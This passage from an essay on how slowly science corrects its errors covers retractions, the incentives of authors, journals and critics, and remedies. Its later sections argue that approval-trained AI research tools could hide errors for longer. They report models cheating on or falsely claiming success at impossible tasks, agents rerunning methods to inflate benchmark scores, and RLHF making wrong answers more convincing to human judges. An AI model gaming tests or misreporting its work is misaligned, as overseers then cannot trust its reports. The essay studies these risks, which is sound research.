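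The results can then pass from reviews into medical guidelines. Xu and colleagues identified 157 guidelines that drew on 68 of the most affected reviews. Those reviews included the 2006 Cochrane review that had relied on so many of Fujii's papers. It used eight trials to compare dizziness after droperidol, an anti-nausea drug, with dizziness after a placebo, and journals later retracted all eight. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery nevertheless described the safety of such drugs as "well established" and cited "valid meta-analyses" in support.

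The true number of misled guidelines could be lower than 157, because a guideline may cite a review for a result that the retracted trials didn't affect. Xu and colleagues list one guideline that did not use the affected result. The number could also be higher, because they searched only for guidelines in English and may have missed others.

More careful checking before publication would have helped with only some of the reviews. About 38% appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so their authors could have known. For the rest, the first retraction came later, and the published review would have needed a correction. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of affected reviews were corrected.

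### Do perfunctory citations matter?

A sceptic could reply that most citations mean very little, since researchers often add references out of habit or to satisfy a reviewer. The evidence supports much of this. In *Status drives how we cite* (2020), thousands of surveyed authors rated 53.6% of their references as having at most a minor influence on their research choices. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) describes a study that judged only about one in seven of 465 citations to be influential.

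Raw citation counts therefore overstate how much research rests on an unsound finding. But the same survey found that references to highly cited papers were about twice as likely as others to have had a major influence, and references to the most famous papers at least three times as likely. The overstatement is therefore smaller for well-known findings, which can also mislead the most people.

Perfunctory citations can also influence readers. Someone who adds a familiar reference to an introduction may not care whether the claim is true, but the next reader sees one more paper that treats it as settled, which is enough to amplify the claim. According to *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices*, an invalid finding does little damage if everyone ignores it, but becomes dangerous once a field accepts it as common knowledge. Perfunctory citations can help it gain that acceptance.

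Researchers have to look at how people used a finding to tell whether they relied on it or only cited it. Leung and colleagues read the articles and sorted the citations into eight types, which Becker Medical Library's *Scholarly Publishing Round-up July 2017* (2017) lists. One type was "perfunctory", so the 72.2% who cited the letter as evidence did more than mention it. The grant proposals in Greenberg's study are stronger evidence of reliance, because applicants used the claim to justify spending money. Meta-analyses provide the clearest test, because a pooled trial contributes to the result whatever the reviewers thought of it, and recalculating the result without that trial shows how much.

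## Who gains and who loses when an error is corrected?

Fast correction mostly benefits people who never hear about it, such as patients who avoid a useless drug or students who avoid a doomed project. It hurts a few others, who know exactly what they are losing, and some of them control how quickly the correction happens.

### Authors and co-authors

A retraction can also reduce citations to an author's earlier, sound work. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, tracked the earlier papers of 1,737 authors who each had one retraction and compared them with controls that had nearly identical citation histories. When someone else had reported the problem, citations to the earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9%, and by 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors had reported it themselves, as they had for 22% of retractions, citations did not fall significantly.

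Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger compared honest error with misconduct in a 2017 study of biomedical researchers. The average loss of citations to earlier work was 10%, and *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* puts the loss at 20% after misconduct. Eminent researchers lost more than others only when the cause was misconduct. Scientists therefore seem to punish honest error less. Whether they also reward owning up is less certain, because authors who come forward probably have more innocent errors to report and may be treated more leniently for that reason.

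An author who finds an error in their own paper usually does better by keeping quiet. In Lu and colleagues' data, a retracted paper lost about 2.9 citations a year, and the author's earlier papers together lost another 2.4 if someone else had reported the problem. An author who confesses therefore loses 2.9 citations a year for certain, while one who stays silent risks losing 5.3. Counting only citations, silence is the better choice unless the chance of exposure is above about 55%, and most unsound papers are probably never caught. Some authors confess anyway, but not many. When Julia Rohrer and colleagues invited psychologists to declare publicly that they had lost confidence in one of their own findings, they received 13 statements, although 44% of researchers in their accompanying survey said they had such a finding.

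Retraction can also end a career. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) found that 45.9% of retracted authors who had stopped publishing did so in the year of the retraction or the year before. Part of this is due to timing, because many students publish only once and journals retract some papers quickly. But retracted authors also left earlier than closely matched authors without a retraction, and the gap was wider when the retraction attracted publicity. Authors in their first few years were the most likely to leave, and more people left after retractions for misconduct or plagiarism than after retractions for mistakes.

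A formal finding of misconduct is even worse for a researcher. Stern, Casadevall and colleagues (2014), in *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications*, counted papers by 44 faculty members before and after the US Office of Research Integrity named them. These faculty members typically published about 92% fewer papers afterward.

Innocent co-authors seem to keep their working relationships. *Costly Collaborations* (2014) found no change in how much they collaborated after a retraction, and Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, found that retraction rarely changed the collaboration networks of authors whose papers were retracted. Both studies can cover only people who keep publishing, so they miss the junior researchers who leave.

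A retraction can also hurt other researchers in the same field. Mohasel Arjomandi cites evidence that related articles lose 5% to 10% of their citations after a retraction, and that the field receives less new funding. The specialists best able to spot an error may therefore lose citations and funding by exposing it.

### Journals and the case of ACM

Correcting errors should make a journal more trustworthy, but readers can't easily tell a careful journal from one with many bad papers. Oppenlaender found that PLoS had retracted about 27 of every 10,000 papers and Elsevier about 4. PLoS may publish more flawed work or may look harder for it, but its higher retraction rate makes it look worse either way. Journals also risk retracting sound papers. The same data include 98 reinstatements, 86 of them at Elsevier.

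ACM, the computing society, describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". The threshold is lower in COPE's guidelines, which ACM follows for only 48 journals. Under those guidelines, a paper should be retracted once it is clear that readers can't trust its results. Oppenlaender found no ACM retraction before 2020, although the society's digital library opened in 1997. All but a handful of ACM's 354 retractions came from the 2021 conference incident. Seven of the ten most common reasons for retraction at the other publishers, including plagiarism and misconduct, did not appear among ACM's retractions. IEEE, which publishes in overlapping fields, announced in 2019 that it would search for bad papers and has retracted thousands.

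Oppenlaender considers the high threshold the most likely explanation. Another possible explanation is that few people report false data to ACM. According to ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update*, only three of the 82 complaints it received in the 2025 financial year concerned falsification or other research misconduct, while 62 concerned authorship, including plagiarism.

But that can't explain the lack of plagiarism retractions. ACM has upheld 115 complaints received since 2017. Many concerned manuscripts it had not yet published and could reject, but its list of example cases also includes several retractions. In one case, an academic had published a former student's thesis work without naming the student as an author. The database Oppenlaender used may therefore be missing some of ACM's retractions.

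Outsiders can't check how many, partly because ACM moves removed papers to a private "dark archive". They can't see which papers are there or why, and someone who has cited one may never learn that it was removed. ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023) warned that telling more people about serious violations would increase the risk of lawsuits and of harm to the violators' reputations. According to Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, ACM also wants most violators to learn their lesson and become useful members of the community again. These are fair reasons to be discreet about penalties, but readers who relied on a removed paper need to know what was wrong with it, even if that embarrasses the authors.

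ACM's latest average also understates how long its cases take. It reports an average of 8.3 months to resolve complaints from 2025, but it had resolved only five of the 76 it took on, so the average covers only the fastest. Almost all complaints from 2022 had been closed, and they took an average of 10.7 months, more than double the 4.7 months for 2019.

### Universities and funders

A university that investigates its own professor risks damage to its reputation, a lawsuit and sometimes a large bill. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified data to win and keep federal grants. Such payments encourage universities to prevent fraud, but also discourage them from looking for fraud that has already happened.

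Most inquiries are confidential, so outsiders seldom learn their findings. Harvard's investigators wrote a 1,288-page report on Francesca Gino, the business professor accused of falsifying data, and it became public only because she sued. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, used the report to compare the original file for one study with the version posted online. Simmons is one of the bloggers Gino sued, so he had a stake in the result, but other readers can now make the same comparison instead of having to trust either Harvard or Gino.

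Secrecy protects people who have done nothing wrong. ACM found no violation in 68 of the 183 complaints it resolved. That justifies confidentiality during an inquiry, but is a weaker reason to hide the evidence after a finding of misconduct.

Funders should want quick corrections, since they pay for research that builds on false results, but their direct losses are small. Stern and colleagues estimated that papers retracted for misconduct between 1992 and 2012 had cost the US National Institutes of Health about $58 million in total, and by 2012 the agency was spending around $30 billion a year. The estimate leaves out undetected fraud and any later studies that relied on false results, which could have cost far more.

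### The people who find errors

In 2014 the obesity researcher David Allison noticed that a paper on children's weight had overestimated an effect more than tenfold. He and others wrote to the journal, and the authors retracted the paper months later. Allison, Andrew Brown, Brandon George and Kathryn Kaiser then tried to get more than 25 other errors corrected. They described the experience in *Nature* in 2016, after about 18 months of work. Editors were often slow or unwilling to act, and one journal's fee for publishing their criticism was $1,716. The four researchers gave up because the work was taking too much of their time, although they had found at least a dozen more errors.

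Critics who do get published earn little credit for it. Ankel-Peters and colleagues asked past editors of the *American Economic Review* why critical comments had fallen from more than 10% of its papers in the 1980s to 2% or 3%. Orley Ashenfelter thought that comments counted for less in tenure decisions. The journal sends each comment to the author of the criticised paper as well as to other reviewers, and Robert Moffitt expected a critic to face "many months of back-and-forth debate". He suspected that many people preferred to write a new paper instead.

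Replications also seem to attract little attention. Coupé, Logchies and Reed (2024), in *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?*, found that 428 economics replications averaged 3.2 citations a year, compared with 35.1 for the papers they tested. But replicators tend to choose famous papers, and someone who skips a replication is unlikely to write a famous paper instead. Coupé and colleagues also compared each replication with papers that cited the same original in the same year, the replicators' other work, and papers in the same journal issue.

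In these fairer comparisons, replications received anywhere from 51% fewer citations to 227% more. The range is wide because a few replications are cited heavily and most are not. Depending on the method, between 51% and 72% of replications were cited less than papers on the same subject. The typical replicator therefore loses a modest number of citations, far fewer than the tenfold gap suggests. There was also some evidence that replications casting doubt on the original were cited more than those confirming it, which could tempt replicators to look for failure.

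These figures cover only published replications. In *The value of replications goes beyond replicability*, Feldman (2025) reports that 12 of 670 manuscripts submitted to a leading social psychology journal in 2019 were replications. He says reviewers call replicators incompetent when a replication fails and call the result unsurprising when it succeeds. Feldman's team has completed more than 120 replications, and he acknowledges that this probably influences his views.

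Critics who report errors can face expensive lawsuits. In August 2023 Gino sued Harvard and the three bloggers behind Data Colada, which had published evidence against her, for $25 million. Supporters donated more than $300,000 towards the bloggers' defence. After a hearing, the bloggers pointed out that Gino could appeal even if the judge dismissed the case.

The bloggers won in September 2024, 13 months after the suit began. Poets & Quants' *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard, Data Colada* (2024) reports that the judge, Myong Joun, rejected the defamation claims against all the defendants, along with the claim that they had conspired against Gino. But a judge ruled that Gino need not pay the bloggers' legal expenses, according to Byrne's *Francesca Gino Wins a Round in Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025).

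Her other claims, against Harvard, lasted another two years. They included breach of contract and sex discrimination (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case*). On 2 November 2026, Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight remaining claims and upheld its power to revoke her tenure (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked him to reconsider the contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

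The outcome is reassuring for critics who publish their evidence, but the bloggers were tenured professors with a large following. A graduate student who read about the case might reasonably conclude that saying nothing is safer.

### How poor methods can spread without dishonesty

These incentives may also affect how many unsound findings researchers produce. In 2016 Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled a field of 100 laboratories in which nobody cheats. Each laboratory has a power, W, which is its chance of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort, e. More effort lowers the laboratory's false positive rate, which is W / (1 + (1 − W) × e), but also means fewer studies.

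With power at 0.8 and effort at 75, the false positive rate is 5%. With effort at 1, the minimum, it is 67%. The model assumes that one hypothesis in ten is true, so its equations give these results over 100 rounds:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies completed | about 63 | 100 |
| True positive findings | 5 | 8 |
| False positive findings | about 3 | 60 |
| Share of positive findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

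The careless laboratory has almost nine times as many positive findings to publish, and laboratories earn credit for publishing them. In each round an old laboratory closes and a new one opens. The new one copies the most successful laboratory in a random group of ten, much as a student learns from a successful supervisor, but its methods differ slightly at random. If only effort can vary, it falls towards the minimum over many rounds. Laboratories end up finding support for almost any hypothesis, true or false, if effort is fixed and power can vary.

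Smaldino and McElreath then added replication. Repeating someone else's study earned half the credit of a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit of a new finding. Effort fell more slowly, but it still fell, because new laboratories copy the most successful ones. If ten careless laboratories each have an 80% chance of exposure, carelessness hurts them on average, but about two will escape with long lists of publications, and new laboratories will imitate those two.

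The model shows what could happen if employers count papers and can't see how carefully people work. But real employers can read the papers, and many scientists care about being right. Research quality also seems to have stagnated rather than collapsed. Smaldino and McElreath found that studies in the social and behavioural sciences had an average chance of only 24% of detecting a small effect, with no improvement over about five decades. SCORE's replication rates showed no clear trend either.

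### Does science correct itself?

John Ioannidis argued in 2012 that science does not necessarily correct itself. Someone has to test a false finding before it can be corrected, and most findings are never tested. When researchers do test one, they may share the original team's biases and confirm the error. A field's reliability can therefore fall as well as rise, and its past successes do not guarantee that its current errors will be found.

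Some fields have improved after changing their rules. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two of 25 trials reported one. Treatments may also have become harder to improve on, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

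Requiring papers to include data and code has a more direct effect. Before the journal *Management Science* introduced such a rule in 2019, only 12% of its papers came with data and code, and independent checkers could reproduce the results of 55% of those. Under the rule, they could reproduce 68% of all papers, and more than 95% of those for which they could obtain the data and run the code.

The *American Economic Review* has required authors to provide their data since 2005, and since 2018 its publisher has employed a data editor to check that each accepted paper's code reproduces the results. Code can reproduce a paper's results and still contain errors, and Ankel-Peters and colleagues doubt that such checks would have found the deeper coding errors behind some of the critical comments published in the journal.

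These cases don't really contradict Ioannidis. Reliability improved because journals and funders refused to publish or pay for work that broke the new rules, which is the kind of deliberate change he asked for.

### Which remedies work?

Journals accept registered reports before the data exist, which removes the reward for exciting results. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Many of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, so the format may explain only part of the gap. Registered reports can prevent unsound findings but don't correct those already in print.

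In 2023 a team of psychologists reported that new findings replicated at very high rates when studies used preregistration, large samples and open materials. The journal retracted the paper less than a year later because the team had wrongly said it preregistered all the analyses. The correction came quickly partly because critics could check that claim against the public records.

Paying people to find errors addresses the lack of reward for doing so. A project at the University of Bern, launched in 2024, pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check a paper, with bonuses of up to 2,500 francs for serious errors. It also pays authors to take part, and pays them more if the reviewer finds nothing serious. But the project needs authors' consent, so it is unlikely to include those with something to hide.

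American law offers much larger rewards to people who expose fraud against the government. The former Duke employee who brought that case received $33.75 million, though the case took about six years. Neither example shows how much payments would shorten the usual detection lag.

Feldman favours what psychologists call the Pottery Barn rule, after the shop sign "you break it, you buy it". Under this rule, a journal that publishes a finding should also publish sound replications of it. This would remove one obstacle, but a journal's policy is not all that matters. The share of comments in the *American Economic Review* collapsed even though its editors reported no explicit change in policy on them. Employers would also have to give people credit for doing replications.

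Deadlines for inquiries are harder to judge, because nobody seems to have tested whether they speed up corrections. US rules for federally funded health research long gave institutions 120 days for a full misconduct investigation, with extensions on request. A revision that took effect in 2026 raised the limit to 180 days, which suggests the old one was unrealistic. A rushed inquiry can also do harm. In 2004 Wakefield's medical school quickly rejected allegations about his paper that a regulator upheld six years later.

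Journals could warn readers before an inquiry decides who is to blame, which would shorten the wait without rushing the inquiry. SAGE has done this more than most publishers, with 467 expressions of concern, or more than one for every three retractions. Its retractions are still slow, but some readers get a warning in the meantime.

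## Why might AI tools rewarded for approval lengthen the lag?

Authors already gain by pleasing reviewers, whether or not their findings are true. Rewarding their AI tools for approval could build the same incentive into the tools. The tools would then make fewer errors that reviewers catch, but perhaps more that take years to find. This could happen without any person or AI model intending to deceive.

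### How approval can favour hidden errors

Suppose an AI research assistant analyses a dataset and the researcher rates its work a few minutes later. If the researcher submits a paper based on the analysis to a journal, the reviewers' opinions arrive within months. A developer could use either the rating or the reviews as the reward in training. But researchers may take many years to learn whether the finding is sound, as they did with elderly priming, or may never learn.

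By then the developer will have replaced the model many times. A newer model's training text may include the failed replication, but nobody goes back to lower the score the original analysis received. Developers could save old outputs and rescore them once the facts were known. However, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that such rewards are hard to train on because they take a long time to collect and may be scarce.

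Training AI tools on quick ratings removes the errors that judges notice. Errors that judges miss remain if they don't affect the rating, and become more common if they improve it by making the work look better.

Suppose a tool can analyse a dataset soundly and get an inconclusive result, or make a subtle mistake and get a striking one. Judges give the sound analysis 6 out of 10. They give the flawed one 9 if they miss the mistake and 0 if they spot it. If they spot it 80% of the time, the flawed analysis averages 1.8 and training discourages it. If they spot it only 10% of the time, it averages 8.1 and training favours it over the sound analysis. With these scores, training favours the flawed analysis whenever judges spot the mistake less than a third of the time.

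Automated judges trained to imitate human ratings will tend to miss the same mistakes that human raters miss. Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. The argument applies to the parts of research that can't be checked this way.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Reviewers catch 80% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones, whoever wrote the paper. No paper contains more than one error, and the journal rejects every paper in which reviewers find one. After publication, readers find 20% of the remaining easy errors each year and 5% of the remaining hard ones, so an easy error lasts five years on average and a hard one lasts 20.

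| Per 100 papers submitted | Written by people | Written with an approval-trained tool |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors made | 20 | 2 |
| Hard errors made | 10 | 20 |
| Easy errors that survive review | 4 | 0.4 |
| Hard errors that survive review | 9 | 18 |
| All errors that survive review | 13 | 18.4 |
| Papers accepted | 83 | 96 |
| Average detection lag of surviving errors | 15.4 years | 19.7 years |

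The tool does well on the measures that a journal or developer can easily see. It cuts total errors from 30 to 22, and more of its papers are accepted. But more unsound findings are published, and they go undetected for longer. Ten years after publication, about 11 of the tool's errors would still be undetected, compared with about six of people's errors. Readers might not notice the change, because the share of published papers that are unsound rises only from 16% to 19%.

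A longer average lag isn't always bad. Suppose the tool removed most of the easy errors and left the hard ones at 10. Only 9.4 errors would survive review, fewer than the 13 that people leave, but the average lag would rise to 19.4 years because nearly all the remaining errors would be hard ones.

A fairer measure is the total number of years that surviving errors go undetected. That total is 200 years for the papers written by people, 182 for this harmless tool and 362 for the tool in the table. The harm therefore depends on whether the tool makes more hard errors than people do. With these numbers, it does more harm than people if it makes more than 11 per 100 papers. The example assumes 20, and only experiments on AI-written research can show whether that is close to realistic.

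### The argument about AI safety research

The most detailed version of this argument concerns alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. AI companies hope to automate much of this research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan that relies on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each generation of agents would help establish whether the next is safe. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goal.

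Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that even if the agents have no hidden goals and don't sabotage the research, they could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, because many of the tasks are hard to supervise. These tasks have no clear test of success, and people's judgement of them is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm if given the chance, so they have to run milder tests and judge how much the results reveal about its behaviour after release.

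People make mistakes in such judgements too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI agent's mistakes may be harder to spot. The first is the effect of approval training described above. The second is that agents may make mistakes no person would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might save a test for secret scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

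Third, copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Fourth, agents can produce far more studies than people can, which makes hidden connections between studies harder to find. Finally, future agents may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

These reasons vary in strength. The first and third follow fairly directly from how developers build models. The second could weaken as reviewers learn which odd mistakes a model tends to make. The fifth concerns systems more capable than people, so today's models provide little evidence for or against it.

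Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from spring 2026 as evidence that current models make such errors. When given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both companies have since released newer models. The results show that models sometimes fake success instead of admitting failure. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, which made the errors easy to catch, so the tests don't show how often models make errors that experts would miss.

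Agents may also start to design the measures that other agents try to score well on. A hidden flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that used it, much as an unsound finding spreads through the papers that build on it.

### When ten studies share one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is competent. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

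Suppose a safe model passes every test, while a dangerous one passes each test half of the time. If a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous at the start, ten passes reduce the chance that it is dangerous to about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory behind the tests is wrong, in which case a dangerous model would pass them all. The chance of danger after ten passes is then about 9%, roughly 90 times as high. A thousand more passes on tests based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

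Safety engineers have ways to map the assumptions that studies share, and Bowkis and colleagues think these could help. But nobody can map a shared assumption they haven't noticed. Choosing a few key studies would simplify the problem, but if an agent chooses them, the result depends on its judgement of which studies matter.

Shared mistakes could lengthen the detection lag in any science. Replication exposes errors partly because a second team makes different mistakes from the first. If both teams use the same AI model to design the study and analyse the data, they may make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. Teams already have this problem when they share a faulty measure or a popular theory, but a widely used AI model could spread the same mistake to more of them.

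### When correction comes too late

Science has often recovered from long-lasting errors. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues credit repeated testing for such recoveries, but note that it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

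They argue that alignment research can't rely on this process at all. If an assessment wrongly concludes that a model is safe, the company may release the model before anyone finds the mistake, and the result could be catastrophic. Even a one-year detection lag would then be too long. The same is true on a smaller scale in medicine, where patients may receive a harmful treatment before anyone finds a trial's errors.

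*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes the underlying problem as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is a direct test but can kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what happens in a human body. Developers who want an AI model to make money can start with an imaginary trading account, then move to a real one and risk some losses. For a superhuman AI that might try to seize control, the direct test is to release it and see whether it does, and a developer might not get a second try.

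This reasoning is strongest for irreversible harms. Developers find and fix faults in today's models after release, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. If each new model were only slightly more capable than the last, a minor accident might reveal a mistaken assessment. Griffin identifies this as a central disagreement, along with how much researchers can learn about superhuman models from experiments on present ones.

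### Four replies

Critics can challenge the general argument by denying any one of at least four assumptions in the worked example. Like the original numbers, the replacements below are hypothetical.

| Reply | Assumption it changes | Surviving errors, people | Surviving errors, tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original example) | None | 13 | 18.4 |
| People also work for approval | People make 20 hard errors, not 10 | 22 | 18.4 |
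| Earnest tools do no worse than people | The tool makes 10 hard errors, not 20 | 13 | 9.4 |
| Checking is easier than producing | Reviewers catch 80% of hard errors, not 10% | 6 | 4.4 |
| Objective tests replace judges | Tests reduce the tool's hard errors to 5 | 13 | 4.9 |

Any one of these changes would make the tool's papers sounder than those written by people. The worked example's conclusion is therefore sensitive to the numbers chosen, and the dispute is about which numbers are realistic.

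### Are people any better?

Human researchers have long worked for approval too, and Smaldino and McElreath's model shows how this can spread careless methods even when nobody cheats. If the literature is already full of hard-to-detect errors as a result, AI tools rewarded for approval may add few more.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors, but argue that approval shapes AI research more. This seems plausible, because a scientist gets a modest number of reviews in a career, while a developer can adjust a model using many thousands of ratings. Scientists also have reasons to avoid errors that reviewers would miss. Many want to know the answer, and an error exposed years later can damage their careers. A model faces no such penalty unless its developers find a way to include one in training.

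Carlsmith also points out that people judge research partly by its content and partly by how someone produced it. They often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to find the truth, which makes up for gaps in their checking. They have less such evidence about an AI model. Trust in a colleague can be misplaced, as it was with Diederik Stapel, but it usually isn't.

Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, argues that AI agents could earn similar trust if they mostly try to do the job and flatter their supervisors no more than human researchers would. Relying on them would then be no worse than relying on the people they replace. In the worked example, the tool would then make at most 10 hard errors.

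Clymer suggests rewarding agents for how they reason, such as whether they respond sensibly to evidence and identify important uncertainties. Judges would grade the agents on questions about which the judges have no strong opinions. They would be less tempted to reward agreement on the effect of student loans on university enrolment, for example, than on gun control. Developers could then test the agents by withholding everything published after 2020 and checking whether they rediscover later findings. Because those findings are already known, developers would not have to wait years for the results.

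Clymer does not claim that such training would work without further research, and thinks it plausible that agents will be extreme flatterers by default. A commenter on the post objects that an agent might be able to tell which questions people know how to evaluate, and could then behave well on those and carelessly on original research. Withholding enough knowledge to prevent this could make the agent much less useful.

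Even if Clymer is right about each agent, total errors could still rise. With 10 hard errors per 100 papers, 9.4 errors reach print when the tool is used. If the tool makes research so much easier that scientists write twice as many papers, 18.8 errors get through, compared with 13 before. Reviewers would also have less time for each paper, so they might catch fewer errors. And the agents could still all make the same mistakes, which is less likely with a varied group of human researchers.

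### Is checking easier than producing?

People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found themselves. For example, checking a mathematical proof is usually easier than discovering one. If checking research is also easier than doing it, reviewers could catch most hard errors, and their approval would be a good guide to truth.

Carlsmith argues that anyone who thinks human researchers could eventually solve alignment by themselves must also think they can recognise a solution, because they have to evaluate their own ideas as they go. AI tools might help them check those ideas, for instance by splitting a long argument into small steps.

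In the worked example, reviewers would need to catch about 64% of hard errors for the tool's papers to be as sound as those written by people. In the experiment with deliberately inserted errors, reviewers found only 29% of them. Reviewers with more time and access to the data would do better, but hard errors are, by definition, difficult to check for. A critic of Clymer's post describes this problem in mathematics and unusual programming tasks, where finding and fixing a language model's plausible mistakes seemed to take longer than doing the work from scratch.

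Splitting the work into steps has limits too. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, an abstract branch of physics, even if each checked only a small part. Bowkis and colleagues add that some steps would still require difficult judgements, and that someone has to combine the answers. Combining them brings back the problem of shared assumptions.

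No one knows what share of hard-to-spot errors in AI safety research gets caught. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning and count how many flaws they found. If the researchers missed simple flaws, they would presumably miss subtle ones too. The post's author never ran the experiment and now thinks the design mostly doesn't work.

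### Can objective tests replace judges?

The fourth reply answers the concern most fully because it removes approval from the reward. If a tool is scored on whether its code runs or its prediction comes true, it gets no reward for a mistake that only looks convincing.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some work, success means improving a number, such as how well a model predicts text. In ordinary science, people must interpret results but can test competing interpretations with further experiments, and mathematicians can check proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and speculation about the future, people can only think and argue. He is optimistic about automating alignment research that researchers can test by experiment, and more worried about automating conceptual research.

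He is optimistic about ordinary science because of its long record of progress. But progress can be slow when nobody runs the available tests, as the replication projects showed. An objective test shortens the lag only if somebody runs it soon, and a developer can use it to train a tool only if it can be run thousands of times. Tests of code and mathematical proofs can be run that often, but ten-year studies of diet cannot.

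*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how well objective tests can guide AI research. In work for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the researchers had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception and flattery. They scored each method on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The agents never saw the questions, and for each fault the researchers kept one benchmark entirely secret. The agents' top-ranked method improved the score on the secret benchmark for all ten faults.

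Chen and colleagues present this as a safer kind of automation than the one Bowkis and colleagues warn about, because it tests methods on benchmarks instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. Using several benchmarks was important because when the agents worked to improve their score on only one, the gains didn't carry over to other tests.

The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, much as a scientist might repeat a study until the result is significant. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported as their best came from these 39 attempts.

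The tests relied more on judgement than this suggests. Language models graded some of the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 ran both the agents and the program that checked their code for rule-breaking. Another set of tests used a different Claude model to question the trained models and grade their answers. If Claude models share a blind spot, several of these safeguards could have missed the same problem.

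The study also contains a small example of evidence that looks different when the results are considered together. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. All ten of the best methods passed, but the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, so none counted against a method on its own, but ten falls out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. The researchers disclose the pattern and acknowledge that their check could rule out only a collapse in ability.

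Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. For such research, Carlsmith proposes automating the testable work first, then using it to find better ways of judging the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that researchers could build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major advances in untestable theory. But he accepts that combining the evidence into a judgement of safety is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about that step, so both sides agree that objective tests are not enough there.

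Carlsmith also expects companies to work hard on evaluation, because AI that produces plausible but faulty work is less useful for profitable research too. This should help with errors that customers notice. Companies have much less reason to fix errors that customers won't discover for 20 years, and those are the errors that approval training is most likely to leave behind.

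## What do tests of AI-written research and AI reviewers show?

The worked example used invented numbers for how often judges miss the errors that approval training leaves behind. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an early experiment on simple tasks, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured something close to this. They had people judge answers that language models gave before and after approval training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard form of that training.

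### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a puzzle. The researchers knew the right answers, but the 45 judges did not. The judges had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

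The researchers trained the models against automated stand-ins, which are much cheaper than people. For reading, one stand-in imitated ratings of similar arguments and another imitated the public's ratings of chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. People then judged the results.

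| Task and training signal | Rise in answers that judges approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, public ratings of chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

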